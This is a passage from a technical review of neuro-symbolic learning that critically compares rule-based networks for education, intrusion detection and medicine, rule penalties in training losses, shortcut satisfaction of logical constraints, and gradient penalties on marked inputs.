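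These choices lower the recall of any model that estimates probabilities well. Only 27% of pupils are low performers, and Grade 3 measures predict Grade 7 results weakly, so few pupils will have an estimated risk above 50%. The effect is clearest in the random forest. On factual knowledge, its AUC is 78, one point below the rule-based network's, but its recall is only 16%, compared with the network's 68%. It ranked the pupils about as well as the network did but labelled only five of them as low performers.

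Models without any rules can differ in the same way. *NEURON* (2026) reports that, in predicting death among intensive-care patients from the same table of data, gradient-boosted trees had an AUC of 0.73 and a recall of 20%, while a neural network had an AUC of 0.74 and a recall of 60%. Adding features from a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of diseases and treatments, raised the AUCs to 0.77 and 0.76 but left recall almost unchanged, at 18% and 61%.

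The maths study's balanced test also provides some evidence for this. In that test, a threshold of 0.5 suits the class sizes, and the rule-based network's lead in recall shrinks to two pupils. However, the test also changes which pupils count as low performers, so it does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

The rules could shift the operating point through KBANN's starting weights. The cognition unit has seven conditions, so with the usual weight of 4 its bias is 6.5 × 4 = 26. The study scaled each measure from 0 to 1, so a pupil in the middle of every scale contributes 7 × 0.5 × 4 = 14. This is far enough below 26 to leave the unit almost completely inactive. The output also needs all four constructs, so the untrained network would label nearly every pupil a low performer. Training then has to move the high performers out of that class, and it may stop before moving them all. This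 would explain the 42 flagged pupils on conceptual knowledge, but the paper does not report the starting weights.

A rough calculation indicates how many more low performers the neural network could have found with a lower threshold. It assumes that the network's scores for low and high performers follow two bell curves of equal width, set just far enough apart to give its published AUC. On conceptual knowledge, a threshold that allowed 23 false alarms would find about 15 of the 25 low performers instead of 4, while the rule-based network found 19. On factual knowledge, a threshold that allowed 7 false alarms would find only about 10, while the rule-based network found 17. The equivalent of a lower threshold therefore explains most of the rule-based network's gain on conceptual knowledge but little of its gain on factual knowledge.

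The study seems to have calculated the two networks' published AUCs in different ways, which makes them hard to compare directly. If a model's only scores are 0 and 1, its AUC equals the average of its recalls for the two classes. For the rule-based network, this average matches the published AUC in all four tests (66, 69, 79 and 71). For the neural network on the imbalanced data, the averages are 62 and 53, while the published AUCs are 76 and 68. The researchers probably used final answers for the rule-based network and scores for the neural network. If so, the rule-based network may rank pupils better than its AUC suggests, and its three-point lead on each imbalanced test is weak evidence either way. Publishing AUCs from the scores of both networks, along with results for class weights and a tuned threshold, would settle the comparison.

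### Rules for knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing uses a pupil's sequence of answers to estimate what the pupil knows, usually by predicting whether the next answer will be right. A tutoring program can use the prediction to choose the next exercise. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), introduced in 2015, makes this prediction with a recurrent neural network, which reads the answers one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one.

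Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, added rules to a recurrent network and called the result Responsible-DKT. Their data are 21,471 answers by 167 sixth-grade pupils to 1,058 maths quizzes on Opiq, an online learning platform that Estonian schools use. They counted a score in the lowest quarter as "incorrect" and any other score as "correct". After removing pupils with fewer than two answers, they put 105 pupils in the training set, 15 in the validation set and 30 in the test set. No pupil is in more than one set, so the models saw none of the test pupils' answers during training.

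Two rules express simple ideas about learning. Two correct answers in a row on the same skill or quiz signal mastery, and three incorrect ones signal non-mastery. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research in which pupils typically needed about seven practice opportunities to master a skill, but they chose lower numbers because many of their sequences are short. The model also has a third path to the prediction, which averages the pupil's earlier answers on the same skill or quiz. In simplified notation:

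```
correct(quiz, step)  if  mastered(quiz, step)
correct(quiz, step)  if  not_mastered(quiz, step)
correct(quiz, step)  if  average_history(quiz, step)
```

The second rule looks wrong because it has non-mastery leading to a correct answer. But training adjusts each rule's weight, and a negative weight makes non-mastery count against a correct answer. The rules thus give the network summaries of a pupil's recent answers, and the network learns their effect, including its direction, from the data. Hooshyar and colleagues note that a user could fix the weights to enforce a rule more strictly.

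### From a rule template to a network

KBANN needs a fixed list of inputs, but one pupil may have answered five quizzes and another several hundred. Responsible-DKT therefore uses lifted relational neural networks, a method that builds a separate network for each example from a common set of rules. "Lifted" means that the rules contain variables, such as "quiz" and "step" above, in place of particular quizzes and steps. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the method to extend earlier work, including KBANN, that could not learn weights for hidden relations written with variables.

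The weighted rules form a template, and the facts about one pupil form an example. A program first grounds the rules, which means finding every way to replace their variables with quizzes and steps so that the conditions hold. Each grounded rule then becomes a unit that receives links from the units for its conditions and links to the unit for its conclusion.

Suppose Anna answers quiz 12 correctly at steps 1 and 2 and faces it again at step 3. Grounding creates a unit for mastered(12, 3) and links it to the unit for correct(12, 3). If Ben answers quiz 80 correctly at steps 39 and 40, his network contains a unit for mastered(80, 41), linked to the unit for correct(80, 41). Both links share one weight because they come from the same rule, so training on an error in predicting Anna's answer also changes Ben's network. A pupil who never answers the same quiz correctly twice in a row gets no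 mastery unit.

The template also contains the recurrent network. One rule passes the network's state from each step to the next, and grounding repeats that rule for the length of the pupil's sequence. Backpropagation can then train the shared weights as in any other network.

*Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that learns both the rules and their weights from data, so an expert does not have to write the template. The resulting networks performed about as well as ones with hand-written rules and were often more compact. However, the learned rules add no outside knowledge, so they could reproduce a spurious correlation in the training data.

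### Results by training share and sequence length

Hooshyar and colleagues compared Responsible-DKT with an ordinary DKT network and with a version of Responsible-DKT that had its rules removed (an ablation). They trained each model on 10%, 50% and 100% of the training data and limited sequences to 10, 50, 100 or 475 answers. The table shows AUC, followed by recall for incorrect answers, which make up about a quarter of all answers.

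| Training share | Longest sequence | Responsible-DKT | Rules removed | Ordinary DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.02 | 0.73 / 0.47 |
| | 50 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| | 100 | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.27 |
| | 475 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.34 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.51 |
| | 50 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
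| | 100 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.47 |
| | 475 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.39 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| | 50 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.45 |
| | 100 | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.34 | 0.76 / 0.49 |
| | 475 | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.49 |

A changed operating point cannot explain these results, because Responsible-DKT has the highest AUC in every row. With all the training data, its AUC is 0.08 to 0.12 higher than that of the better of the other two models. With a tenth of the data, it reaches an AUC of 0.88 on long sequences, compared with 0.80 for ordinary DKT trained on all the data.

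Recall is less consistent. Hooshyar and colleagues write that Responsible-DKT has better recall for incorrect answers regardless of sequence length or training share, but their table contains two exceptions. In the first row, its recall is 0.18, against 0.47 for ordinary DKT, although its AUC is higher. It ranked the answers better but seldom gave incorrect answers more than a 50% probability of being incorrect. With a lower threshold, it would probably have had the higher recall.

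The test set is small for such detailed comparisons. The published error rates for sequences of up to 10 answers are consistent with 232 predictions, 49 of them for incorrect answers. With all the training data, Responsible-DKT would then have found 31 of the 49, ordinary DKT 22 and the version without rules 19. Answers by the same pupil tend to be similar, so 232 predictions for 30 pupils carry less information than predictions for 232 different pupils would. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how results vary across data splits or random starts.

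The researchers also measured how often a prediction moved in the wrong direction, such as upwards after an incorrect answer. On the longest sequences, this happened in 36% of updates with Responsible-DKT and 44% with ordinary DKT. The mastery rules reward runs of correct answers, so some improvement on this measure follows from the design.

### What the ablation removes

An ablation can show that a gain comes from the rules if it changes nothing else. Hooshyar and colleagues state that their control lacks only the rule module and keeps the encoding of the answers, the recurrent network and the output. They do not say outright whether the averaged history is part of that module, but it probably is, because they leave it off the list of parts they kept and include it in their analysis of the rules' influence.

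The averaged history may account for much of the gain. It summarises how the pupil has done so far on the same skill or quiz, which helps predict the next answer even without a theory of mastery. An older method, performance factor analysis, predicts answers from little more than counts of past successes and failures. In the analysis of Responsible-DKT, the averaged history applied 284 times, the mastery rule 219 times and the non-mastery rule 49 times. The averaged history also had the highest average activation. A version that kept the averaged history and dropped only the two mastery rules would isolate their effect. Giving ordinary DKT the same summaries as extra inputs would test whether the logical form of the rules adds anything.

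With the least data and the shortest sequences, the two models without rules have AUCs of 0.56 and 0.73, even though both are recurrent networks of the same size trained on the same answers. This gap is larger than Responsible-DKT's lead over ordinary DKT in the same setting. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that differences in training, such as processing whole sequences instead of small batches, may be responsible. With all the training data, the two models differ by at most 0.03, so those results are firmer evidence of some benefit from the rule module, including its averaged history.

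### Comparisons by other groups

Unlike the game study, the two later studies found differences in recall that amounted to more than one or two people, and they also tested the model without its rules. But the same research group designed all three studies, and the later tests cover only 91 and 30 pupils. No independent group appears to have repeated any of them. The closest substitutes are studies of rules and networks on other tabular data.

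The best designed of these studies concerns intrusion detection, in which a program inspects network traffic for signs of an attack. *DeepWeave* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combined a neural network with rules such as "a high rate of connection requests and many incomplete connections suggest a flooding attack". It compared this model with the same network without rules, trained on the same examples with the same random seeds, and repeated the comparison for five samples of the training data. Both models were trained on equal amounts of harmless and malicious traffic, so neither had an advantage from class balancing.

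The table shows macro-F1, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaged over all classes. The figures in brackets are the share of harmless traffic that set off an alarm. The column headings give the number of training examples per type of attack. Packets are single units of data, and flows are whole exchanges between two computers.

| Model | Packets, 50 | Packets, 5,000 | Flows, 50 | Flows, 5,000 |
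|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.632 (7.5%) | 0.863 (1.3%) | 0.595 (7.1%) | 0.789 (1.3%) |
| Rules alone | 0.725 (4.6%) | 0.857 (0.7%) | 0.584 (14.2%) | 0.603 (12.4%) |
| Random forest | 0.884 (1.7%) | 0.995 (0.0%) | 0.679 (4.9%) | 0.771 (2.9%) |
| Network and rules, "Anchored" | 0.977 (0.1%) | 0.985 (0.0%) | 0.833 (0.8%) | 0.919 (0.8%) |
| Network and rules, "Same-Class Boost" | 0.644 (7.1%) | 0.822 (1.6%) | 0.672 (4.5%) | 0.810 (1.8%) |

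The Anchored version had a higher macro-F1 than the plain network and raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold would have raised more of them, so the gain does not come only from a different threshold. The gain was largest with 50 examples per attack. Similarly, Responsible-DKT kept most of its AUC when training data were scarce.

Saad and colleagues used a program, rather than experts, to derive the rules. It drew on a larger pool of past traffic than the 50 examples per attack that the plain network received, so part of the gain may come from additional data. The result also depends heavily on how the rules and the network interact. Under "Same-Class Boost", in which rules can only strengthen the network's prediction, the combined model was hardly better than the network on packets and worse with 5,000 examples. A random forest, which needs no rules, did slightly better than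 the Anchored version on packets once it had 5,000 examples per attack.

In medicine, *NeuroSymAD* (2025) uses a language model to extract rules from clinical guidelines and research, and adds them to networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease. It trains each model from ten random starts and compares the results with and without the rules using a paired statistical test. This is a useful standard for the education studies, which could follow it with little computation because their networks are small.

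### Shortcuts that remain untested

None of these results shows that rules stopped a network from relying on a particular shortcut. In the maths study, gender is an obvious candidate for such a shortcut. SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction, ranked gender as the neural network's most influential feature for factual knowledge, and being a boy pushed the prediction towards "high". Gender belongs to none of the four constructs in the rules, so the researchers could reasonably hope that the rule-based network would rely on it less.

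Yet gender still influenced the network through the added unit, head1. In the rules the researchers extracted from the network for conceptual knowledge on the imbalanced data, gender was among the strongest contributors to that unit, and it also influenced the unit for learnt knowledge. In the game study, cheese had also entered the network through an added unit. Comparing recall for low-performing boys and girls would directly test whether a model uses gender as a shortcut, because such a model should miss more of the boys. The test set has only 25 low performers, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison over many splits.

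In knowledge tracing, a network might rely on a different spurious correlation. If most pupils answer a certain quiz correctly, the network can predict "correct" for that quiz without considering what the pupil knows. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which DKT models performed substantially worse on test sets with balanced answers, which suggests that the models had relied partly on such patterns. The mastery rules concern the pupil's own record, so they might well reduce this reliance. To find out, the researchers could select test answers so that each quiz has as many incorrect as correct ones, and compare the models with and without the rules.

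Saad and colleagues came closest to dealing with known shortcuts. They deleted automatically generated rules that depended on identifiers specific to one recording or on known flaws in the benchmark data, and removed addresses and timestamps from the network's inputs. They also trained on traffic from office networks and tested on traffic from Internet-of-Things devices, and report that the rules improved transfer. This is a real distribution shift, but many features change at once, so the test cannot show which spurious correlation the rules helped the network resist.

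## Rules added to the training loss

KBANN and Responsible-DKT turn rules into units and links, so the designer has to build the network around the rules. A penalty in the training loss works with almost any network. During training, a program measures how far the network's outputs break a rule and adds that amount to the usual loss:

total loss = data loss + λ × rule violation

The data loss is normally cross-entropy on the labels, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the rule. The rule has no effect when λ is zero, while a very large λ makes the network follow the rule even where the labels contradict it. Calculating the violation usually requires no label, so training can also apply the rule to unlabelled examples, which are cheaper to collect and may include cases where a spurious correlation does not hold.

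Gradient descent requires a measure of rule violation that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. A true-or-false value is unsuitable because a tiny change to a weight hardly ever turns a broken rule into a satisfied one. The main methods differ in how they convert logical rules into such a measure.

### Semantic loss

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) treat each output as the probability that one statement is true, independently of the others. They add up the probabilities of every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

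Suppose a network gives three classes the outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule is that exactly one class is correct. Three combinations satisfy it:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first class is true | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Only the second class is true | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Only the third class is true | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 |

The sum is 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The loss reaches zero only when one output is 1 and the others are 0. In this example, its gradient raises the first output and lowers the other two, so training strengthens whichever class is already ahead. If the network favored that class because of a chest drain, the loss makes it more confident in the same answer.

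Xu and colleagues tested this rule on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on FASHION, a similar collection of clothing images. They kept the labels of a few training images and used the rest without labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy on held-out images, averaged over ten runs for MNIST.

| Data | Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
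| MNIST | No penalty | 78.5 | 94.3 | 99.3 |
| | Entropy penalty | 96.3 | 98.3 | – |
| | Semantic loss | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FASHION | No penalty | 69.5 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| | Semantic loss | 86.7 | 89.7 | 89.8 |

The gains from semantic loss are large when few images are labelled and disappear when all of them are. Part of the gain comes from extra data, because the network without a penalty did not use the unlabelled images. The entropy penalty, which discourages uncertain predictions without using a logical formula, gained about 18 points on MNIST with 100 labels, compared with 20 for semantic loss.

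Rules that restrict the output more than "choose one class" can help more. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) used language models to write rules as logical formulas. When a formula was equivalent to the correct rule, semantic loss changed the F1 score by an average of only 0 to 0.02. But it added 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku, where the rules exclude almost every way to fill the grid. One faulty formula allowed only 2% of the combinations allowed by the correct rule, so it contradicted most of the training labels.

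Semantic loss depends only on what a rule means, so two equivalent wordings give the same loss. It can be hard to compute, because a rule about many statements can be satisfied by an enormous number of combinations of true and false values. Finding their total probability may require specialised reasoning software or be impractical.

### Fuzzy logic and DL2

Fuzzy logic avoids this enumeration by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and calculating the truth of a rule from its parts. In the product version, with a and b as the truth values of A and B:

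- "not A" is 1 − a.
- "A and B" is ab.
- "A or B" is a + b − ab.
- "A implies B", read as "not A, or B", is 1 − a + ab.

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) applies this idea to rules with variables, such as "every raven is black". A neural network supplies the truth value of "raven" or "black" for each object, and a formula combines the results for all objects. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for "for all":

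truth = 1 − (average of (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the truth value of the rule for object i, and a larger p makes the formula stricter by giving exceptions more influence. If the truth values for four objects are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the result is 0.8 with p = 1 and 0.6 with p = 2.

Unlike semantic loss, these calculations depend on how the rule is written. "A" and "A and A" mean the same thing, but with a = 0.7 their product values are 0.7 and 0.49. In some versions, the gradient can also be zero. One popular alternative defines "A and B" as a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. When a and b are both 0.2, the result is 0 and small changes to either value don't affect it, so this term gives no gradient for making A and B true.

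*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) turns rules built from comparisons between numbers into a loss. The requirement x ≤ y has a loss of max(x − y, 0), "and" adds the losses of its parts, and "or" multiplies them. The total loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. One rule for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, requires the total probability of "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" to be close to 0 or close to 1. If "close" means within 0.05 and the total probability is 0.6, the loss is (0.6 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.6) ≈ 0.19. *DL2* reports that training with this rule made errors less severe, so that a network might mistake a boy for a man rather than for a bicycle.

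DL2 can also search for inputs outside the training set that break a rule, and train the network on them. This matters for shortcuts because a network may satisfy a rule on every training image but break it on slightly altered ones.

### Learning from a rule-following teacher

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, put rules into the training targets. At each step, they adjust the network's current predictions to agree better with the rules, and call the adjusted version the teacher. The network itself, the student, then learns from a weighted mix of the true labels and the teacher's predictions. This transfer is called distillation. The teacher's probability for an answer y is proportional to:

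student's probability of y × e^(−C × λ × (1 − truth of the rule if the answer is y))

C is a constant, set to 6 in the experiments, and λ is 1 for an ordinary rule. The main example is classifying sentences as positive or negative, with the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. Suppose the student gives "superb acting but a dull film" a 60% chance of being positive, and the clause "a dull film" a 10% chance. The rule's truth value is then 0.55 for the answer "positive" and 0.95 for "negative". As a result, the teacher gives the full sentence only about a 12% chance of being positive.

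A network that counts admiring words would often violate this rule, so the rule could plausibly counter that shortcut, but the results do not isolate this effect. On a standard set of 1,821 test sentences, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student, or about 29 more sentences classified correctly, and to 89.3% for the teacher. Training with an ordinary penalty for disagreement between the sentence and its second clause gave only 87.5%. On two other data sets, the student gained 0.3 and 0.7 points. About 15% of sentences contain "but", and reporting accuracy separately for those sentences would show more clearly whether the network had learned the rule.

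The student may also gain only part of the teacher's improvement. In a task that labels the names of people, places and organisations, the F1 score was 89.6 without rules, 89.9 for the student and 91.2 for the teacher. The teacher still applies the rules at test time, so most of its gain came from correcting the network's answers rather than from what the network had learned.

### Setting the strength of a rule after training

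With an ordinary penalty, the user chooses λ before training and has to retrain the network to change it. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepCTRL, a method that lets the user change the rule's weight without retraining. The network has a data encoder for the task and a rule encoder for the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 multiplies the rule encoder's output and the rule loss, while 1 − α multiplies the data encoder's output and the data loss. Training draws α at random, mostly near 0 or 1, so that the network learns to work at any setting and the user can pick α for each use.

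In one test, the network predicted the motion of a double pendulum with friction. The pendulum's energy cannot rise, and Seo and colleagues chose α so that more than 90% of predictions on validation data obeyed this rule. On test data, 80.2% obeyed it, compared with 71.6% for a fixed λ chosen in the same way. With both methods, fewer predictions obeyed the rule on test data than on validation data, even though the data came from the same simulation.

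Their test on heart disease is closer to the problem of spurious correlations. The data cover 70,000 patients, and the rule is that higher systolic blood pressure raises the risk. To apply the rule, the program slightly raises the blood pressure in a patient's record and penalises the network if the predicted risk falls. Seo and colleagues then mixed "usual" patients, for whom high pressure went with disease and low pressure with health, and "unusual" patients, for whom the opposite held. Unusual patients were common enough in the training data that the rule did not help. Prediction error there rose steadily with α, and a network without the rule did better than DeepCTRL at every setting.

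When Seo and colleagues applied the trained model to a group of mostly usual patients, the error instead fell steadily as α rose. In groups with fewer usual patients, an intermediate α was best. The rule therefore improved predictions after a distribution shift, even though it had looked harmful on the original data. But the researchers designed the shift around the relationship that the rule describes, and found the best α by measuring the error on the new patients. A hospital without labels for its new patients could not measure this error, so it would have to judge how far to trust the rule.

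The experiment also exposes a problem with choosing λ by accuracy on validation data that resemble the training data, as users normally do. If a rule stops a network from using a shortcut, accuracy on such data may fall, in which case users will tend to pick a λ close to zero.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

A network might have one output for "lung edge visible" and another for "pneumothorax", with the simplified rule that a visible lung edge implies a pneumothorax. For an emergency patient with a collapsed lung but no chest drain yet, the network correctly gives the lung edge a = 0.9. But it relies on drains for the diagnosis, so it gives pneumothorax b = 0.1. The penalty for breaking the rule should correct the diagnosis by raising b.

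The truth of the rule is 1 − a + ab = 0.19. Its slope is a, or 0.9, with respect to b and −(1 − b), or −0.9, with respect to a. The gradient therefore lowers the lung-edge value a as strongly as it raises the diagnosis value b. If gradient descent acted directly on a and b, b would approach 1 while a approached 0, so the network would give the right diagnosis but report no lung edge. If a started at 0.5, it would reach 0 when b was only 0.25. The rule would then be fully satisfied even though the network still missed the collapsed lung.

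The same effect occurs with other formulas. Semantic loss for the same rule is −log(1 − a + ab), which changes the size of both slopes but not their ratio. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 has no separate treatment of "implies" and also rewrites it as "not A, or B".

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, show that typical data make the imbalance worse. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so for "all ravens are black", a and b are usually both near 0. The slope is then about −1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". Summed over a whole data set, most of the push goes into denying that things are ravens.

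One could instead define the truth of "A implies B" as b/a, capped at 1. For the emergency patient, the gradient then pushes b (the diagnosis) up nine times as hard as it pushes a (the visible lung edge) down. But with a = 0.1 and b = 0, the slope for b is 10, so the push towards "pneumothorax" is strongest when there is probably no visible edge. Van Krieken and colleagues reject this version and propose one that weakens the gradient where the rule is already nearly true or the case is clear. In their experiments, the combinations of operators that gave the best learning results did not obey the usual laws of logic.

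### A loss that tracks how a rule is satisfied

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks take this shortcut. They removed the labels from every 6 in the MNIST training data and replaced them with the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule either by learning to classify the image as a 6 or by not classifying the upside-down image as a 9.

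Their own method gives each way of satisfying the rule an adjustable weight. For "not A, or B", the cost is:

τ × cost of "not A" + (1 − τ) × cost of B

The method learns τ, a value between 0 and 1, along with the network, so the loss can differ between images that satisfy the rule in different ways. It also replaces a fixed λ with a weight recalculated during training from the average violation. This weight grows as violations shrink.

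The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The columns on the rule are for images of 6s. USPS is a different collection of handwritten digits, which was not used in training.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | Rule satisfied | Satisfied by answering "6" | USPS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
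| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 80.2 |

With semantic loss or DL2, the network obeyed the rule on more than 90% of 6s but didn't learn to answer "6", so measuring only rule satisfaction would have made both methods look successful. Both also transferred worse than the network without the rule. With the new method, the network learned the missing digit and came within two points of the 82.1% that a network trained on fully labelled data reached on USPS.

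Rule satisfaction was also a misleading measure of accuracy in another of their tasks, predicting the shortest distance between points in a network of roads or similar links. The rules were that distance is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter. DL2 raised rule satisfaction from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error rose from 8.90 to 14.21. The new method raised rule satisfaction to 69.0% and reduced the error to 7.09.

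Li and colleagues prove that their loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, and that a stricter rule never has a lower loss. Neither result guarantees that training will find the intended way of satisfying a rule. In the digit test, the labelled 9s probably helped by increasing the loss if the network stopped recognising 9s. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same kind of failure and warns that it is a particular problem when rules supply most of the supervision, which is also when rules could help most.

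### When a penalty works against a shortcut

A penalty can counter a shortcut only if following the shortcut breaks the rule on an example used in training. If drains and disease always occur together in the training images, a network that relies on drains never breaks the rule about the lung edge, so the penalty has no effect at any value of λ. Adding unlabelled X-rays from an emergency department could help, because some patients there have a visible lung edge and no drain, and the network would break the rule on their images.

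Even then, the output for the lung edge has to reflect whether the edge is visible. In the example above, that output was 0.9 and the output for the diagnosis was 0.1, so the violation, a − ab, was 0.81. If the network had also learned to detect "lung edge" by looking for drains, both outputs might be 0.1. The violation would then be only 0.09, although both outputs would be wrong. Labeling the lung edge on some images without drains would help to prevent this, and would also penalize the network for satisfying the rule by denial. But this requires the kind of extra annotation that group balancing and last-layer retraining need.

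A rule that applies only to outputs does not limit which inputs the network uses. For example, a network can satisfy "exactly one class is correct" with any shortcut that gives confident predictions. The blood-pressure rule in DeepCTRL compares the network's predictions for two versions of the same record, so it does restrict how the network uses an input, but only blood pressure. To directly discourage reliance on drains, the penalty would have to measure how much the prediction depends on them.

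### Spatial language and other shifted tests

In *Neuro-symbolic Training for Spatial Reasoning over Natural Language*, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) tested whether rules learned on artificial text help with other text. They trained two small language models, BERT and Flan-T5, to answer questions about where objects are. The penalty used 79 rules, such as "if x is above y, then y is below x", each with λ = 1, and the capped b/a version of "implies". A program worked out the steps to the answer from the facts in each story and turned them into extra questions, and the loss penalised inconsistent answers.

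This training used SpaRTUN, an artificial data set that records the reasoning steps. Premsri and Kordjamshidi then trained each model further on the data set it would be tested on. The test therefore measures whether the rules give a model a better start, not how well it performs on unfamiliar kinds of text. A control model went through the same two stages without the rules.

The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on StepGame, another artificial data set, by the number of reasoning steps in a question.

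| Training | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame only | 98.5 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| SpaRTUN, then StepGame | 98.5 | 93.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 58.8 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| The same, with rules | 98.7 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 44.1 |

The rules lowered accuracy by up to 2.2 points on questions with three to five steps and raised it by up to 3.9 points on longer ones. This fits the idea that rules help most when a model must chain many facts. However, the extra artificial examples had a much larger effect than the rules, adding 12 points on ten-step questions.

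Gains on text written by people were smaller or less certain. ReSQ contains questions about realistic scenes, and its published percentages fit a test set of 610 questions. If that is the size, BERT answered one more question correctly with the rules, and Flan-T5 answered thirteen more. On the original SpartQA-Human test, which appears to have 143 questions, BERT gained five correct answers and Flan-T5 gained nine. However, Flan-T5's control had done worse than the same model without any SpaRTUN training, and the gain over that simpler model is two questions. The results don't show how much scores varied across random starts, and none of the tests targets a known shortcut.

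Work from 2026 is mixed on whether rules help under distribution shift. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites successes in highly structured tasks, such as adding numbers longer than those in training or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks. It calls for research on when such structure helps and how much the benefit depends on the rules remaining valid in the new setting.

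*Position* (2026), which argues that neural solvers need symbolic checks, reports that solvers with near-perfect results on familiar puzzles break the rules much more often when the difficulty changes. One of them, AKOrN, still violated constraints at a rate of about 10.5% on shifted Sudoku puzzles with its maximum computing budget. Rule penalties have the same weakness, although the AKOrN result does not test them. They act only during training, so nothing forces the network to obey the rules on a new input. Systems that execute the rules at prediction time can enforce them on new inputs.

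## Rules about which features a model may use

Someone who knows that chest drains mislead a network can write a rule about the drain rather than about the network's answers. The rule can forbid the drain from affecting the diagnosis, or allow it to affect the diagnosis in only one direction. Such a rule is usually easier to write than a domain theory because it doesn't require a description of a collapsed lung.

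### Penalising the use of marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the rule "this input is irrelevant" into the training loss. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter in each example, such as the pixels that show a drain. In the formula, A is 1 for a marked input and 0 for any other:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

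g = ∂/∂x (Σₖ log pₖ)

The first sum runs over every input x of every example. The input gradient g measures how fast the sum of the log probabilities of all classes k changes when x changes slightly. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights θ.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one for a visible lung edge and one for a drain, each 1 if present and −1 if absent. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through the logistic function to get p, the probability of pneumothorax. In every training image, the edge and the drain are either both present or both absent. These two networks then fit the images equally well:

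| | Weight on edge | Weight on drain | Cross-entropy per image | g² for the drain | p for a collapsed lung without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.049 | 3.28 | 0.27 |
| Network 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.95 |

With two classes, g for the drain is the drain's weight times (1 − 2p). For network 1 and an image with both features, that is 2 × (1 − 1.905) = −1.81. The labels give no reason to prefer network 2, and the usual penalty on large weights is smaller for network 1 (1² + 2² = 5, against 3² = 9). Only the gradient penalty favours network 2, which recognises an undrained pneumothorax.

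Validation data that contain the same shortcut are a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising its strength, λ₁, until the gradient penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. For network 1, that value is about 0.015. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

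One test of the method used Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to one corner of each MNIST digit. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When the experimenters marked the squares as features the network should not use, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reaches on the original digits.

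Marking every image may be unnecessary. In a task with tiny coloured images and two equally valid rules, marking about 1,000 images (5%) made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### Rules about direction

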